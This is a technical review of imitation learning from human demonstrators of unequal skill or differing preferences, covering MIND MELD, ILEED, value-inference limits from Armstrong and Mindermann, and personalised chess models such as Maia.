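Suppose a teacher always turns the wheel 50% too far. When the right angles are 20, 40 and −30 degrees, she gives 30, 60 and −45, so the differences are −10, −20 and +15. If we simplify the model to d = w × a, where a is the angle she gives and d is the difference, then w = −1/3 fits all three exactly. When she turns the wheel 90 degrees on a new course, the program records 60. A second teacher, who turns 20% too little, gets w = +1/4, and his 48 degrees also become 60. A pooled model would have to use one w for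 both teachers, and the best compromise is about −0.2. Her corrections would then be 19% too strong instead of 50%, but his would be 36% too weak instead of 20%.

The real networks can also shift a correction in time. But their only inputs are wheel angles and the vector, so they can't detect that a teacher is steering towards an obstacle.

### How well the repaired corrections taught the car

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports a pilot with 34 people and twelve calibration drives. The method improved people's corrections by 63% on a drive held out of training. The pilot did not test whether a car would learn more from the improved corrections.

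In the main experiment, Schrum and colleagues trained the networks on data from 76 people and then recruited another 42, each of whom taught three cars in random order. One learned by behaviour cloning, one by DAgger and one by DAgger with repaired corrections. All three started from the same first demonstration. The repair brought the new teachers' calibration corrections 37.6% closer to the right answers, compared with 55% for the people in the training set.

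By the seventh round, every car that learned from repaired corrections had reached the ball at least once, while some cars trained with each alternative never did. After nine rounds, more than 80% of the cars that learned from repaired corrections had reached it three times, compared with fewer than half of the others. The average distance from the ball at the end of a drive was 20.4 with MIND MELD, 24.8 with DAgger and 28.2 with behaviour cloning (the paper gives no unit). Participants also rated MIND MELD more favourably.

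| MIND MELD compared with | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Times the car reached the ball | 2.1 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| Trust (1 to 5) | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Likeability (1 to 9) | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 9) | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | −8.1 | −10.0 |

The difference in workload is odd, because people do the same task whether they are teaching with DAgger or MIND MELD. The difference remained when Schrum left out the questionnaire's items on performance and frustration. Still, people may remember the teaching as easier when the car learned well.

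The comparison favours MIND MELD in one respect, because only its car benefited from the calibration drives, for which the researchers had computed the right steering at every moment. They could also have trained the DAgger car on this steering data, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

Only part of the improvement depends on using the teacher's own vector. Schrum repaired each teacher's corrections with the vector of another participant, chosen at random, and retrained the cars. The average distance from the ball rose from 20.4 to 22.2 (p = .0016), which was still better than DAgger's 24.8. More than half of the advantage over DAgger therefore remained with the wrong person's vector, presumably because many teachers make similar mistakes. The method helped most with teachers who were late (r = .36).

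### What the vectors correlated with

In the pilot, the vectors correlated strongly with how far people over- or under-corrected (r = −.69) and with how early or late they corrected (r = .70). The correlations were weaker in the main experiment, which had 118 people (r = −.47 and .49). The signs of all four correlations are arbitrary.

Experience with video games had a weak correlation of .19 in both studies, which was statistically significant with 118 people (p = .038) but not with 34 (p = .28). The pilot found no significant correlation with driving experience or with any of five personality traits.

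Schrum and colleagues found that the vectors differed by gender (p = .0015), although the model never received anyone's gender. This was one of twelve tests, but the result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Only ten of the participants were women. If the other 24 were men and the test was an ordinary two-sided one, the p-value implies a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. With equal numbers of men and women, a gap that size would let someone guess a person's gender correctly from the vector about three times in four. Small samples often exaggerate such gaps, and the researchers declined to interpret this one. In the main experiment, gender had no significant effect on how close the cars came to the ball.

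A vector can reveal a sensitive trait even when that trait is left out of the data, so a company that stores the vectors may hold information its users never agreed to give. The risk grows if the vectors are transferred between machines. Schrum proposes translating a person's vector from one robot to another, such as from a car to a robot arm, so that people don't have to calibrate each one. Schrum also notes that some users may not want to share the private information that personalisation needs, and plans to study when they would.

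### When the teacher wants something else

The method assumes that each calibration drive has a right answer that the teacher would accept. If so, the difference between her steering and the planner's is an error, and removing it helps her teach what she meant. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge in the pilot paper that they assume a single best solution, the shortest path to the goal, and that some drivers might prefer a scenic route.

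Suppose a driver keeps a wide margin around obstacles because she values caution. The planner's route passes close by, so she turns the wheel 40 degrees where the planner would turn it 20, and she turns earlier. She does this at every obstacle, which makes her look exactly like someone who over-corrects and anticipates. In the simplified model, her vector becomes w = −1/2. On a new course, she turns the wheel 60 degrees to stay well clear of a wall, the program records 30, and the car learns to pass close to the wall. By the study's measure, her corrections have improved, because they are now closer to the planner's. She could get her margin back by turning the wheel 120 degrees, but only if she worked out that the program was halving her steering angles.

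More calibration drives wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that she differs from the planner. If the habit is more common in one group, perhaps women or older drivers, the program would override that group's preferences more often than other people's.

The assumption was reasonable for the experiment, since few people have strong preferences about how to drive to an orange ball among blocks. But the researchers never told participants to take the shortest path. Cars taught with MIND MELD took more direct routes than those taught with DAgger, and Schrum suggests that participants intended this, but calls the idea speculative. In a further test, the researchers replaced the right answers with increasingly distorted ones. MIND MELD kept its lead over DAgger until the distortion exceeded 15%, so the planner doesn't have to be perfect, but the cautious driver disagrees with it 100%.

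*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a line of work that makes the opposite assumption. Beginning with Bajcsy and colleagues, this research treats a person's push on a robot as evidence of what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) looks for information about a person's goal in the timing of a correction, which MIND MELD treats as a source of error. A system that interprets corrections this way could respect the cautious driver's margin, but it might also mistake a clumsy teacher's over-steering for a wish to stay far from walls.

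### Telling the teacher, and copying the driver

MIND MELD repairs a teacher's corrections without telling her, so she never learns what she is doing wrong. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) instead uses her vector to give her spoken advice, such as to turn the wheel a bit less. It locates the vector that a perfect teacher would have, measures how far hers is from it, and words its advice to match. Another network re-estimates her vector from ordinary teaching, so she doesn't have to repeat the calibration drives.

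In the first of three studies, with 27 people, advice about over- and under-correcting moved people's vectors towards the perfect one, but their timing got worse as their steering improved. One group followed advice designed to make them worse teachers. Their trust in the robot hardly changed (−0.01 on average), while trust rose by 0.56 among those who got good advice. In the second study, with 39 people, advice on both faults at once worked better than none. In the third, 60 people taught the car on new courses, and by the last round the cars of those who received advice finished closer to the goal (p = .045).

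These results show that a teacher's habits can change within a session, whereas MIND MELD fits the vector once and assumes it stays correct. Advice has an advantage for the cautious driver, because the robot tells her to turn less and she can refuse. But the group that followed bad advice suggests that many people wouldn't refuse.

Schrum's later system, MAVERIC, treats differences between drivers as preferences rather than errors. Thirty people used a motion simulator to drive on a virtual two-lane highway with light traffic. Four of them were professional drivers who each showed several styles. The system learned a vector for each style that predicts speed, following distance, lane changes and how aggressive the drivers said they were. Moving a vector along the direction associated with aggression makes the car drive more boldly or more cautiously than the driver it was learned from.

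Another 24 people then rode in a car that copied their own driving and in bolder and more cautious versions of it. The copy matched their average speed with 93.6% accuracy, but more than 20% of them preferred the bolder car and more than 25% preferred the more cautious one. People who rated themselves as more conscientious tended to find the cautious car more competent relative to the copy (ρ = −.71 between conscientiousness and the copy's lead in perceived competence). Schrum calls this analysis exploratory.

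When a driver departs from the planner, neither system can distinguish a mistake from a choice. Schrum proposes that the robot ask people what they intended, then keep the parts of their demonstrations that reflect a preference and correct the rest.

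## Demonstrators of unequal skill: vectors that decide whom to believe

MIND MELD could measure people's errors only because a planner supplied the correct steering for the calibration drives. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, which doesn't need to be given correct actions. It uses recorded actions, each labeled with the person who took it, to estimate both how skilled each person is and what a skilled person would do. ILEED learns one policy for all users, and a demonstrator's vector determines only how much that policy learns from her.

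### Judging observers without an answer key

The idea comes from statistics. Several observers may record the same fact about a patient and disagree, and nobody can find out who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Each observer has a table that gives, for every true answer, the probability of each answer she might record. The EM algorithm fills in the tables as follows:

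1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each observer's records with the guesses to estimate her table.
3. Use the tables to work out new probabilities for the true answers, then return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

This gives reliable observers more influence. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the observers make mistakes independently. One observer who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her answer. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time, and who agree with each other, give odds of only 5.4 to 1. If the two disagree with her, the method therefore gives her answer the higher probability.

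Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, gave each person a vector. They studied people who label pictures, for instance by saying whether a photograph shows an indigo bunting. In their model, person j says yes to picture i with probability

Φ((ŵ_j · x_i − τ_j) / σ_j),

where x_i lists features of the picture, ŵ_j holds the weights that the person gives them, σ_j is her level of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold τ_j is high for someone who hates false alarms and low for someone who hates to miss a bird. That is closer to a value than to a skill. The model could also find "schools of thought" among the labellers, and Gomes, Welinder and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdclustering*, went on to model people who sort pictures by different criteria.

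Beliaev and colleagues borrowed the idea of multiplying a person's vector by a vector for the item, but their model includes only competence, with no threshold or schools of thought. They also faced two difficulties that picture labelling doesn't have. Demonstrators may never reach the same states, and the best policy in a state may be a distribution over actions instead of a single answer.

### Fitting the skill and the policy together

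ILEED gives person i an expertise between 0 and 1 in each state s:

ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · w_i).

The state vector f(s) comes from a shared network and describes how much each of several hidden skills matters in that state. The person's vector w_i describes how good she is at each skill, and σ is the logistic function. Her policy is then a mixture of the best policy π* and random choice among the |A| available actions:

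π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|.

For continuous actions such as a robot arm's movements, the model instead divides the variance of the best policy by ρ, so less expert people's actions vary more around the same center.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three actions and two skills. In a state that needs only the first skill, f(s) = (1, 0), and the best policy takes the first action 80% of the time. Demonstrator 1 has the vector (50, −1.79), so her expertise there is almost exactly 1 and she does the same. Demonstrator 2 has the vector (−1.79, 50), so his expertise is σ(−1.79) = 0.143 and he takes the first action with probability 0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857/3 = 0.40. In a state that needs only the second skill, their roles are reversed. Behaviour cloning averages the two demonstrators and takes the best action 60% of the time in both states. ILEED recovers the best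 policy's 80% and has a lower loss (0.807 against 0.865).

Nobody tells the program the best policy or the expertise. Gradient descent adjusts the policy, the state network and the people's vectors together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

L = −average of log π_i(a | s).

In the formula for π_i, ρ_i determines how much the policy learns from each person. If ρ_i is 1, the person's records affect the policy as they would in behaviour cloning. If ρ_i is 0, her predicted actions are random whatever the policy is, so her records give the policy zero gradient and it learns nothing from her.

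### When the best policy can be recovered

Suppose everyone at a junction with two options goes left 70% of the time. The best policy might be to go left 70% of the time, with everyone following it perfectly, or it might be to always go left, with everyone having an expertise of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Both explanations make identical predictions, so the loss is the same for both and can't be used to tell which is right.

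Beliaev and colleagues prove that the choice is unique under certain conditions. They assume that the true state vectors are known and that each is a weighted sum of others, f(s₀) = Σ_k α_k f(s_k). This ties expertise in one state to expertise in others. To make the policy more decisive in s₀, the model has to divide everyone's expertise there by some factor C₀, and because of the tie this requires changes elsewhere too. The best policy is unique if no set of factors with C₀ ≠ 1 satisfies

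σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s₀)/C₀) = Σ_k α_k σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s_k)/C_k)

for every demonstrator i. Each additional demonstrator adds an equation but no new factor, so with many people such a coincidence becomes unlikely.

The condition fails when each person has a single expertise value for all states, because the same factor everywhere then satisfies every equation. Three of the paper's four experiments used single values because values that varied by state brought no improvement. The fits in those experiments may still have found the best policy, but the proof does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that every demonstrator follows a noisier version of the same policy.

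### Robots, grid worlds and chess

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%. In their tables, it scored highest in 13 settings, tied in eight and did worse than another method in two, so the 21 evidently includes the ties.

Seven of the settings use demonstrations by people. Six operators controlled a robot arm that had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The dataset's makers had rated two of the operators as better, two as okay and two as worse. The strongest comparison method was behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, which has memory but no information about who gave each demonstration.

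| Operators in the training data | Success without identities | Success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The gain is 7 to 8 points with two operators of the same grade, 3 to 4 with four operators of different grades, and nothing with all six, where skill varied most. This is odd for a method that works by separating the skilled from the unskilled. One possible reason is that the larger sets contain enough good demonstrations for an ordinary network. It is hard to be sure with three training runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 6.8 points.

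The other 16 settings are small grid worlds with ten simulated demonstrators, who follow a trained policy part of the time and otherwise act at random. The clearest result comes from a world with obstacles, where ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1 and behaviour cloning scored 0.18 when one demonstrator was competent and nine were almost entirely random. But behaviour cloning scored only 0.63 when all ten were 99% competent, so unequal skill was not its only problem there. The simulated demonstrators also fit ILEED's assumptions exactly, because the simulation used the same formula as ILEED.

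In a further test that needed the full vectors, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others. ILEED scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator, 0.19 for a version with one expertise value per person and 0.10 for a version without identities. So it can combine the strengths of demonstrators who are good at different things. When all three demonstrators were good at everything, ILEED scored slightly less than they did (0.89 against 0.94).

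The chess test used endgames with only kings and pawns, from about 10 million online games. Beliaev and colleagues sorted the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. Without the ratings, ILEED gave the groups expertise values of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, from weakest to strongest. The order is correct, though the top two are nearly equal. ILEED's policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for behaviour cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

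The assumption of one best policy suits chess, since a move in such an endgame either keeps the win or loses it, whatever the player's taste. It suits overtaking a slow car less well, because the best way to do that can depend on what the driver prefers.

### Seventy drivers pass left and thirty pass right

Suppose 100 equally competent drivers face a single state with two actions, and 70 always pass on the left while 30 always pass on the right. Beliaev and colleagues did not test this case, but it can be worked out with a short calculation.

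A pooled model predicts 70% left and 30% right, which gives an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. ILEED can achieve a lower loss if its best policy is always to pass left. The seventy who pass left then have an expertise of 1 and a loss of zero. The thirty who pass right never follow that policy, so ILEED fits them best by modelling their choices as random. Their expertise falls towards 0 and each of their passes has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693, so the average loss across all passes is 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.208.

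| Best policy | Expertise of the 70 | Expertise of the 30 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% left, 30% right | 1 | 1 | 0.611 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.485 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.208 |

ILEED's best fit therefore describes thirty competent drivers as having no skill, and its policy ignores them, only because they are outnumbered. A driver who passes on the right a thousand times in a row is unlikely to be choosing at random, but random choice is the only kind of error in the model. More records of the same kind would not change the result, nor would records from other states in which the same people split the same way.

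Records of situations in which everyone agrees can change the result. Suppose all 100 drivers act alike in 90% of their recorded decisions, such as braking for a red light, and split 70/30 in the rest. If each driver has one expertise value, rating the thirty as unskilled now makes the model worse at predicting their braking. If the policy is "always left" in the split decisions, the best-fitting expertise for the thirty is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.098. Giving everyone full expertise and letting the policy split 70/30 lowers the loss to 0.061, so the thirty are not rated as less skilled. The two losses are equal when the drivers act alike in 70% of decisions, and below that, discounting the thirty again gives the lower loss.

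This protection disappears when expertise can vary by state. If the state vectors separate overtaking from braking, the model can rate the thirty as perfect at braking and hopeless at overtaking, which lowers the loss to 0.021. ILEED can therefore discount people's demonstrations precisely where they disagree with the majority, using the same state-dependent expertise that let it combine three specialists.

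The result also depends on the number of available actions. With 20 actions instead of two, random choice would produce a pass on the right only one time in 20. Explaining the thirty as random would then give an average log loss of 0.3 × ln 20 = 0.90, compared with 0.611 for a split policy. In the one-state example, the split policy has the lower loss when there are eight or more actions. So ILEED doesn't always erase a minority, but it does whenever explaining the minority as low-skilled gives the lower loss. The split policy is the same as the pooled model, so it serves each driver no better.

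One remedy is to give each person a second vector for style, so that the policy can pass right for those who pass right. All 100 drivers then have full expertise and zero loss. But if someone consistently made a real mistake, the style vector would fit it equally well, and the policy would copy it.

### The same behaviour fits many values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every state according to what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into her behaviour, π = p(R). An observer knows only π and wants to infer R.

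A driver who always passes on the right may prefer the right and drive competently, may prefer the left but confuse the two sides every time, or may have no preference and steer right by reflex. All three descriptions predict every one of her passes. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If an assistant acts on a reward function chosen from behaviour alone, the outcome could be at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

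The observer in this argument already knows what the driver would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. That makes the problem worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a perfect expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, adds that a learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints if the data omit part of their situation. For example, if the data omitted a driver's broken left mirror, the driver would seem to prefer the right.

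Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not help. Any program that contains a planner and a reward can compute the person's behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into one of three absurd explanations:

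- The person wants nothing and follows the behaviour as a fixed rule.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

These explanations are never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing any explanation also adds little length. Someone who pursues R well behaves exactly like someone who pursues −R as badly as possible, and the second program needs only two extra minus signs.

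The last part of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all her biases, including details such as an irrelevant number shifting the price she will pay for chocolate more than the price she will pay for wine. This could be wrong if human behaviour comes from something like values and errors working together, since the shortest program might then contain both. Even so, simplicity would not distinguish that program from one that reverses both her values and how she acts on them.

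### Evidence that can separate a value from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as a mistake. A program needs some of these assumptions too, and it cannot learn them by watching behaviour.

One way to supply them is to use tasks with known answers, as MIND MELD's calibration drives did. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Their simulated people looked for rewards in small mazes, and most had a bias, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. One version of the system used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to learn how a person plans, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A planner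 that acted on the inferred rewards obtained 89.5% of the possible reward, averaged over the simulated people. Assuming people are perfectly rational gave 67.0%, and assuming they are rational apart from random noise gave 79.7%.

A second version, with no known rewards, started from a model of a perfectly rational person and adjusted both the planning and the rewards to fit the behaviour, which gave 86.4%. Without that starting point, the figure fell to 2.6%, yet the version without it was the best at predicting behaviour. For an unbiased demonstrator in new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from rationality. It had learned the wrong rewards and a wrong model of the demonstrator's errors, and the two cancelled out. A low prediction loss, which is all that ILEED optimises, is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what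 people want.

Shah and colleagues also found that, for the unbiased demonstrator, neural networks that learned to plan recovered only 86% to 89% of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98.1%. Their method also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task. The 100 drivers present a more basic obstacle, because there is no known right answer about which side to pass on. Someone first has to decide which tasks have right answers, and that decision already separates mistakes from preferences.

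The simplest alternative is to ask people what they prefer. A driver who says "I prefer the right" gives evidence that her passes could not. But people's accounts of themselves can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which answers changed with the order of the questions, and in which people revised their view of the rational choice after hearing an argument. People also overlook their own biases. A stated preference is therefore useful evidence, but a system that treats it as final would adopt whatever answer the wording of the question produced.

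A program can also start from errors that most people share. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who begins a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will not conclude that she wanted to miss it. A known bias can even reveal more about what a person values than perfect rationality would. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where a rational person retreats from a hole whichever reward she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers, so only the optimist's behaviour reveals her preference. If the program assumes the wrong bias, however, it will infer the wrong values.

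ILEED makes such an assumption, that mistakes are random, which is reasonable for slips of the hand but poor for habits. It also doesn't assume at the outset that most people are competent. Adding a penalty on low expertise estimates would protect the thirty drivers only until enough of their passes were recorded to outweigh it.

### Estimating quality in recent robot learning

*Learning to Discern*, by Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), allows for different demonstrations being equally successful. People rate the quality of a small batch of demonstrations, and the system learns what makes one better than another by comparing short segments. The resulting evaluator also worked for new demonstrators with different styles. Using ratings directly addresses ILEED's weakness, since a rater can give equal marks to a pass on the left and a pass on the right. It also means that the raters decide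 what counts as good.

Later methods often judge single demonstrations, or single moments in them, rather than the people who gave them. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists CUPID, a 2025 method that selects training data by estimating how each example influences the trained robot. Other work looks at whether the robot's body can perform the demonstrated motion at all, since a robot with a shorter arm than the demonstrator's may be unable to use even an excellent demonstration. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) continues this line of work.

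Allshire and colleagues' T-shirt-folding robot used an operator's identifier to choose whom to imitate, while LEOS-IL, the method in *Imitating the Imperfect*, uses identity to find out who is skilled, as ILEED does. LEOS-IL models each demonstrator as a mixture of one good policy and one bad policy, and measures expertise as the share of the demonstrator's actions that come from the good one. The bad policy doesn't have to be random, so the method can represent systematic mistakes.

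LEOS-IL trains a network to predict which demonstrator took each action. Actions that come mostly from the same few people are probably all good or all bad. The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each person's expertise, then trains a policy in a simulator with the scores as rewards. With six simulated demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its estimates were almost exact. On a task with a four-legged walker, it earned a reward of 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. The comparison is uneven because ILEED cannot train in a simulator and the demonstrators' mistakes came from a half-trained policy instead of random choice. When all six demonstrators were poor, with expertise between 0.05 and 0.15, LEOS-IL still ranked them correctly but overestimated their expertise. In one task, it gave 0.179 to a demonstrator whose true value was 0.05.

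Two details of the method matter for people who differ in taste. If the estimated expertise values are nearly equal, the program treats this as a failure and starts again, so it never returns the result that everyone is equally skilled. The program also cannot determine on its own which of the two policies is good, much as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. An expert checks the labels of up to five actions, and if most are wrong, the program swaps the good and bad labels for everyone. In the published tests, a single check worked about as well as five.

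LEOS-IL would probably find two policies among the 100 drivers, one for each side, and the expert's check would determine which one counts as skilled. If the expert passes on the right, the method could rate all seventy drivers who pass on the left as unskilled.

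## Chess players and laboratory choices: predicting and recognising individuals

Values matter less in chess than in driving, because nearly all chess players want to win and a chess program can score every legal move, whereas nobody can say which side is the right one for passing a slow car. Chess players therefore differ mostly in skill or style. Chess also provides far more data per person than the earlier cases. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, and chess websites record every position, every move and both players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

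### From rating bands to single players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained Maia, a family of nine neural networks, on games from the free chess website Lichess. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band to predict the move a person made, even if it was a bad one. The tests left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

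The best Maia network predicted about 53% of human moves. Versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched 33% to 41%, and versions of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The strongest versions of Stockfish were better than the weaker ones at predicting players of almost every level. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish looks, which is how chess sites usually make an engine beatable, therefore did not make its play more human. Each Maia network did best on players near its own rating band. Letting Maia look ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

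Each Maia network still pools the players in its band. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, instead built one network per player. For each of 400 people who had played at least 20,000 games, they took the Maia network for the 1900 band and continued training all its weights on that person's games. These personal networks predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 points better than the best Maia network did. The researchers repeated the training for players with fewer games to find out how many games the method needs.

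| Games played | Nearest Maia network | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personal training made the predictions worse with 1,000 games, probably because the network memorised chance patterns in so few games. It began to help at 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that playing that many takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it.

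The personal networks kept their advantage through the whole game, although almost no position after the fifteenth move by each side had appeared in training, so they had not simply memorised openings. They also predicted blunders better. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest using this in coaching, to find mistakes that a player's own network predicts and the general one does not. Others at her level tend to avoid such mistakes, so she can probably learn to avoid them too. ILEED, which also learned from online chess, gives weak players' moves less influence, but a coach needs to know exactly which mistakes a weak player makes.

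### 256 numbers per player

*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate networks with one shared network and a vector for each of 47,864 players. The vector changes the network's weights, whereas the Personalized Neural Tree takes its vector as part of the input.

Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W₀. An adapter is a small correction to that table, stored as two narrow tables A and B whose product has the same size as W₀. Because A and B are narrow (here 16 columns), they contain far fewer numbers than W₀ does. The system has 32 adapters that all players share, and player p's vector z_p determines how much of each one she gets:

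α_pi = exp(z_pi) / Σ_k exp(z_pk)

A_p = Σ_i α_pi A_i,  B_p = Σ_i α_pi B_i

h = (W₀ + A_p B_pᵀ) x

The shares α_pi are positive and add up to 1, and h is the layer's output. For example, a single weight might have W₀ = 5 and two adapters, with A₁ = 1 and B₁ = 2 for the first and A₂ = −1 and B₂ = 1 for the second. A player with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets A = 0.8 and B = 1.9, so the weight becomes 5 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 6.52. For a player with equal shares, A is 0 and the weight stays at 5. With shares of 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to 4.12.

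The real system cuts every adapter into eight slices and mixes each slice separately, so a player's vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. The same vector sets the mixture in all 24 places where the network has adapters. All the players' vectors together total about 12 million numbers, fewer than the 15.7 million weights of the base network. Giving each player a separate network would take about 750 billion weights.

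The model with vectors predicted 59.0% of moves on average, compared with 54.4% for the base network. The adapters also add five million shared weights, so some of the improvement may come from the larger network rather than the vectors. In a direct comparison, the method came within one point of separately trained networks and used about 1% of the computing time per player. It also raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football.

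Omi and colleagues found that a player's vector of 256 numbers reflects both skill and style. When they split one player's games into batches and fitted a vector to each, these vectors were much more alike than the vectors of different players. Moving a weak player's vector step by step towards a strong player's raised the win rate at a roughly steady pace. To isolate one element of style, they averaged the vectors of the players who made the most use of having both bishops, then subtracted the average of all players. Adding the result to 2,000 other players' vectors made those players' models use the bishops more, with modest effects on the rest of their play.

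### Starting from players who resemble the newcomer

Another design grew out of *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the separate Maia networks with a single one and gave each rating band a learned vector. It predicted 53.25% of moves in its own tests, compared with 51.4% for the best of the older networks. The follow-up by Tang and colleagues, Maia4All, turns these band vectors into vectors for individuals:

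1. The program picks the most active players in each of eleven rating bands and calls them prototypes. Each prototype gets a vector, which starts as a copy of the band's vector.
2. Training adjusts the prototypes' vectors and the shared network together, so that the network learns to respond to differences between individuals.
3. For a newcomer, a second network reads her moves and estimates which prototypes she resembles. A weighted average of the closest prototypes' vectors becomes her starting vector.
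4. Adaptation then adjusts only her vector to fit her games.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 110 held-out players, using about 20 games (800 positions) from each.

| Model | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 51.3% |
| Maia-2, band vector | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a fitted player vector, no prototypes | 51.9% |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating band | 52.5% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% |

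Fitting a vector in the original network added very little, probably because that network had been trained with only eleven different vectors and nothing in its training required it to respond to finer differences. Starting from similar players instead of the rating band added 0.7 points, while giving the program 500 games instead of 20 added only 0.4.

Freezing the shared network helps when there are few games. With 20 games, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of moves with the network frozen and 53.0% when adaptation could also change the network. A record of 800 moves contains many accidents, such as a mouse slip or an opponent's strange opening, and a network that is free to change can memorise them. With 500 games, Maia4All did better when the network could change, predicting 53.95% of moves compared with 53.65% when it was frozen. *Matilda* (2026) also adds small player vectors to a frozen model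 of human moves.

This method has no suitable vector for a newcomer who plays like none of the prototypes. Accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues took prototypes from only one part of the rating range. Even the full set consists of the most active players in each rating band, so those players determine how the model can represent everyone else.

Maia4All's gain of nearly two points is small, though no model could come close to 100% accuracy, since a player does not always make the same move in the same position. Better pooled models have raised accuracy at least as much. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses players' ratings but no individual vectors, and *Amadeus* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57.1% for Maia-3. The test games differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

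### Recognising a player from the moves

Players can be identified very reliably from their moves, even though knowing who is playing improves predictions by only a few points. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran each player's separate network, 400 in all, on an unknown player's games and chose the one that predicted the most moves. With 100 games, this identified the right player 98% of the time, although they had not trained the networks to recognise anyone.

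Another paper by the same group, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021), trained a network only to recognise players. The network turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and a player's vector is the average over their games. Training moves the vectors of games by the same person closer together and those of games by different people further apart. The player's vector cannot be used to predict a move.

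| Method | Games by the unknown player | Candidates | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 10 | 400 | 86% |
| Separate networks | 100 | 400 | 98% |
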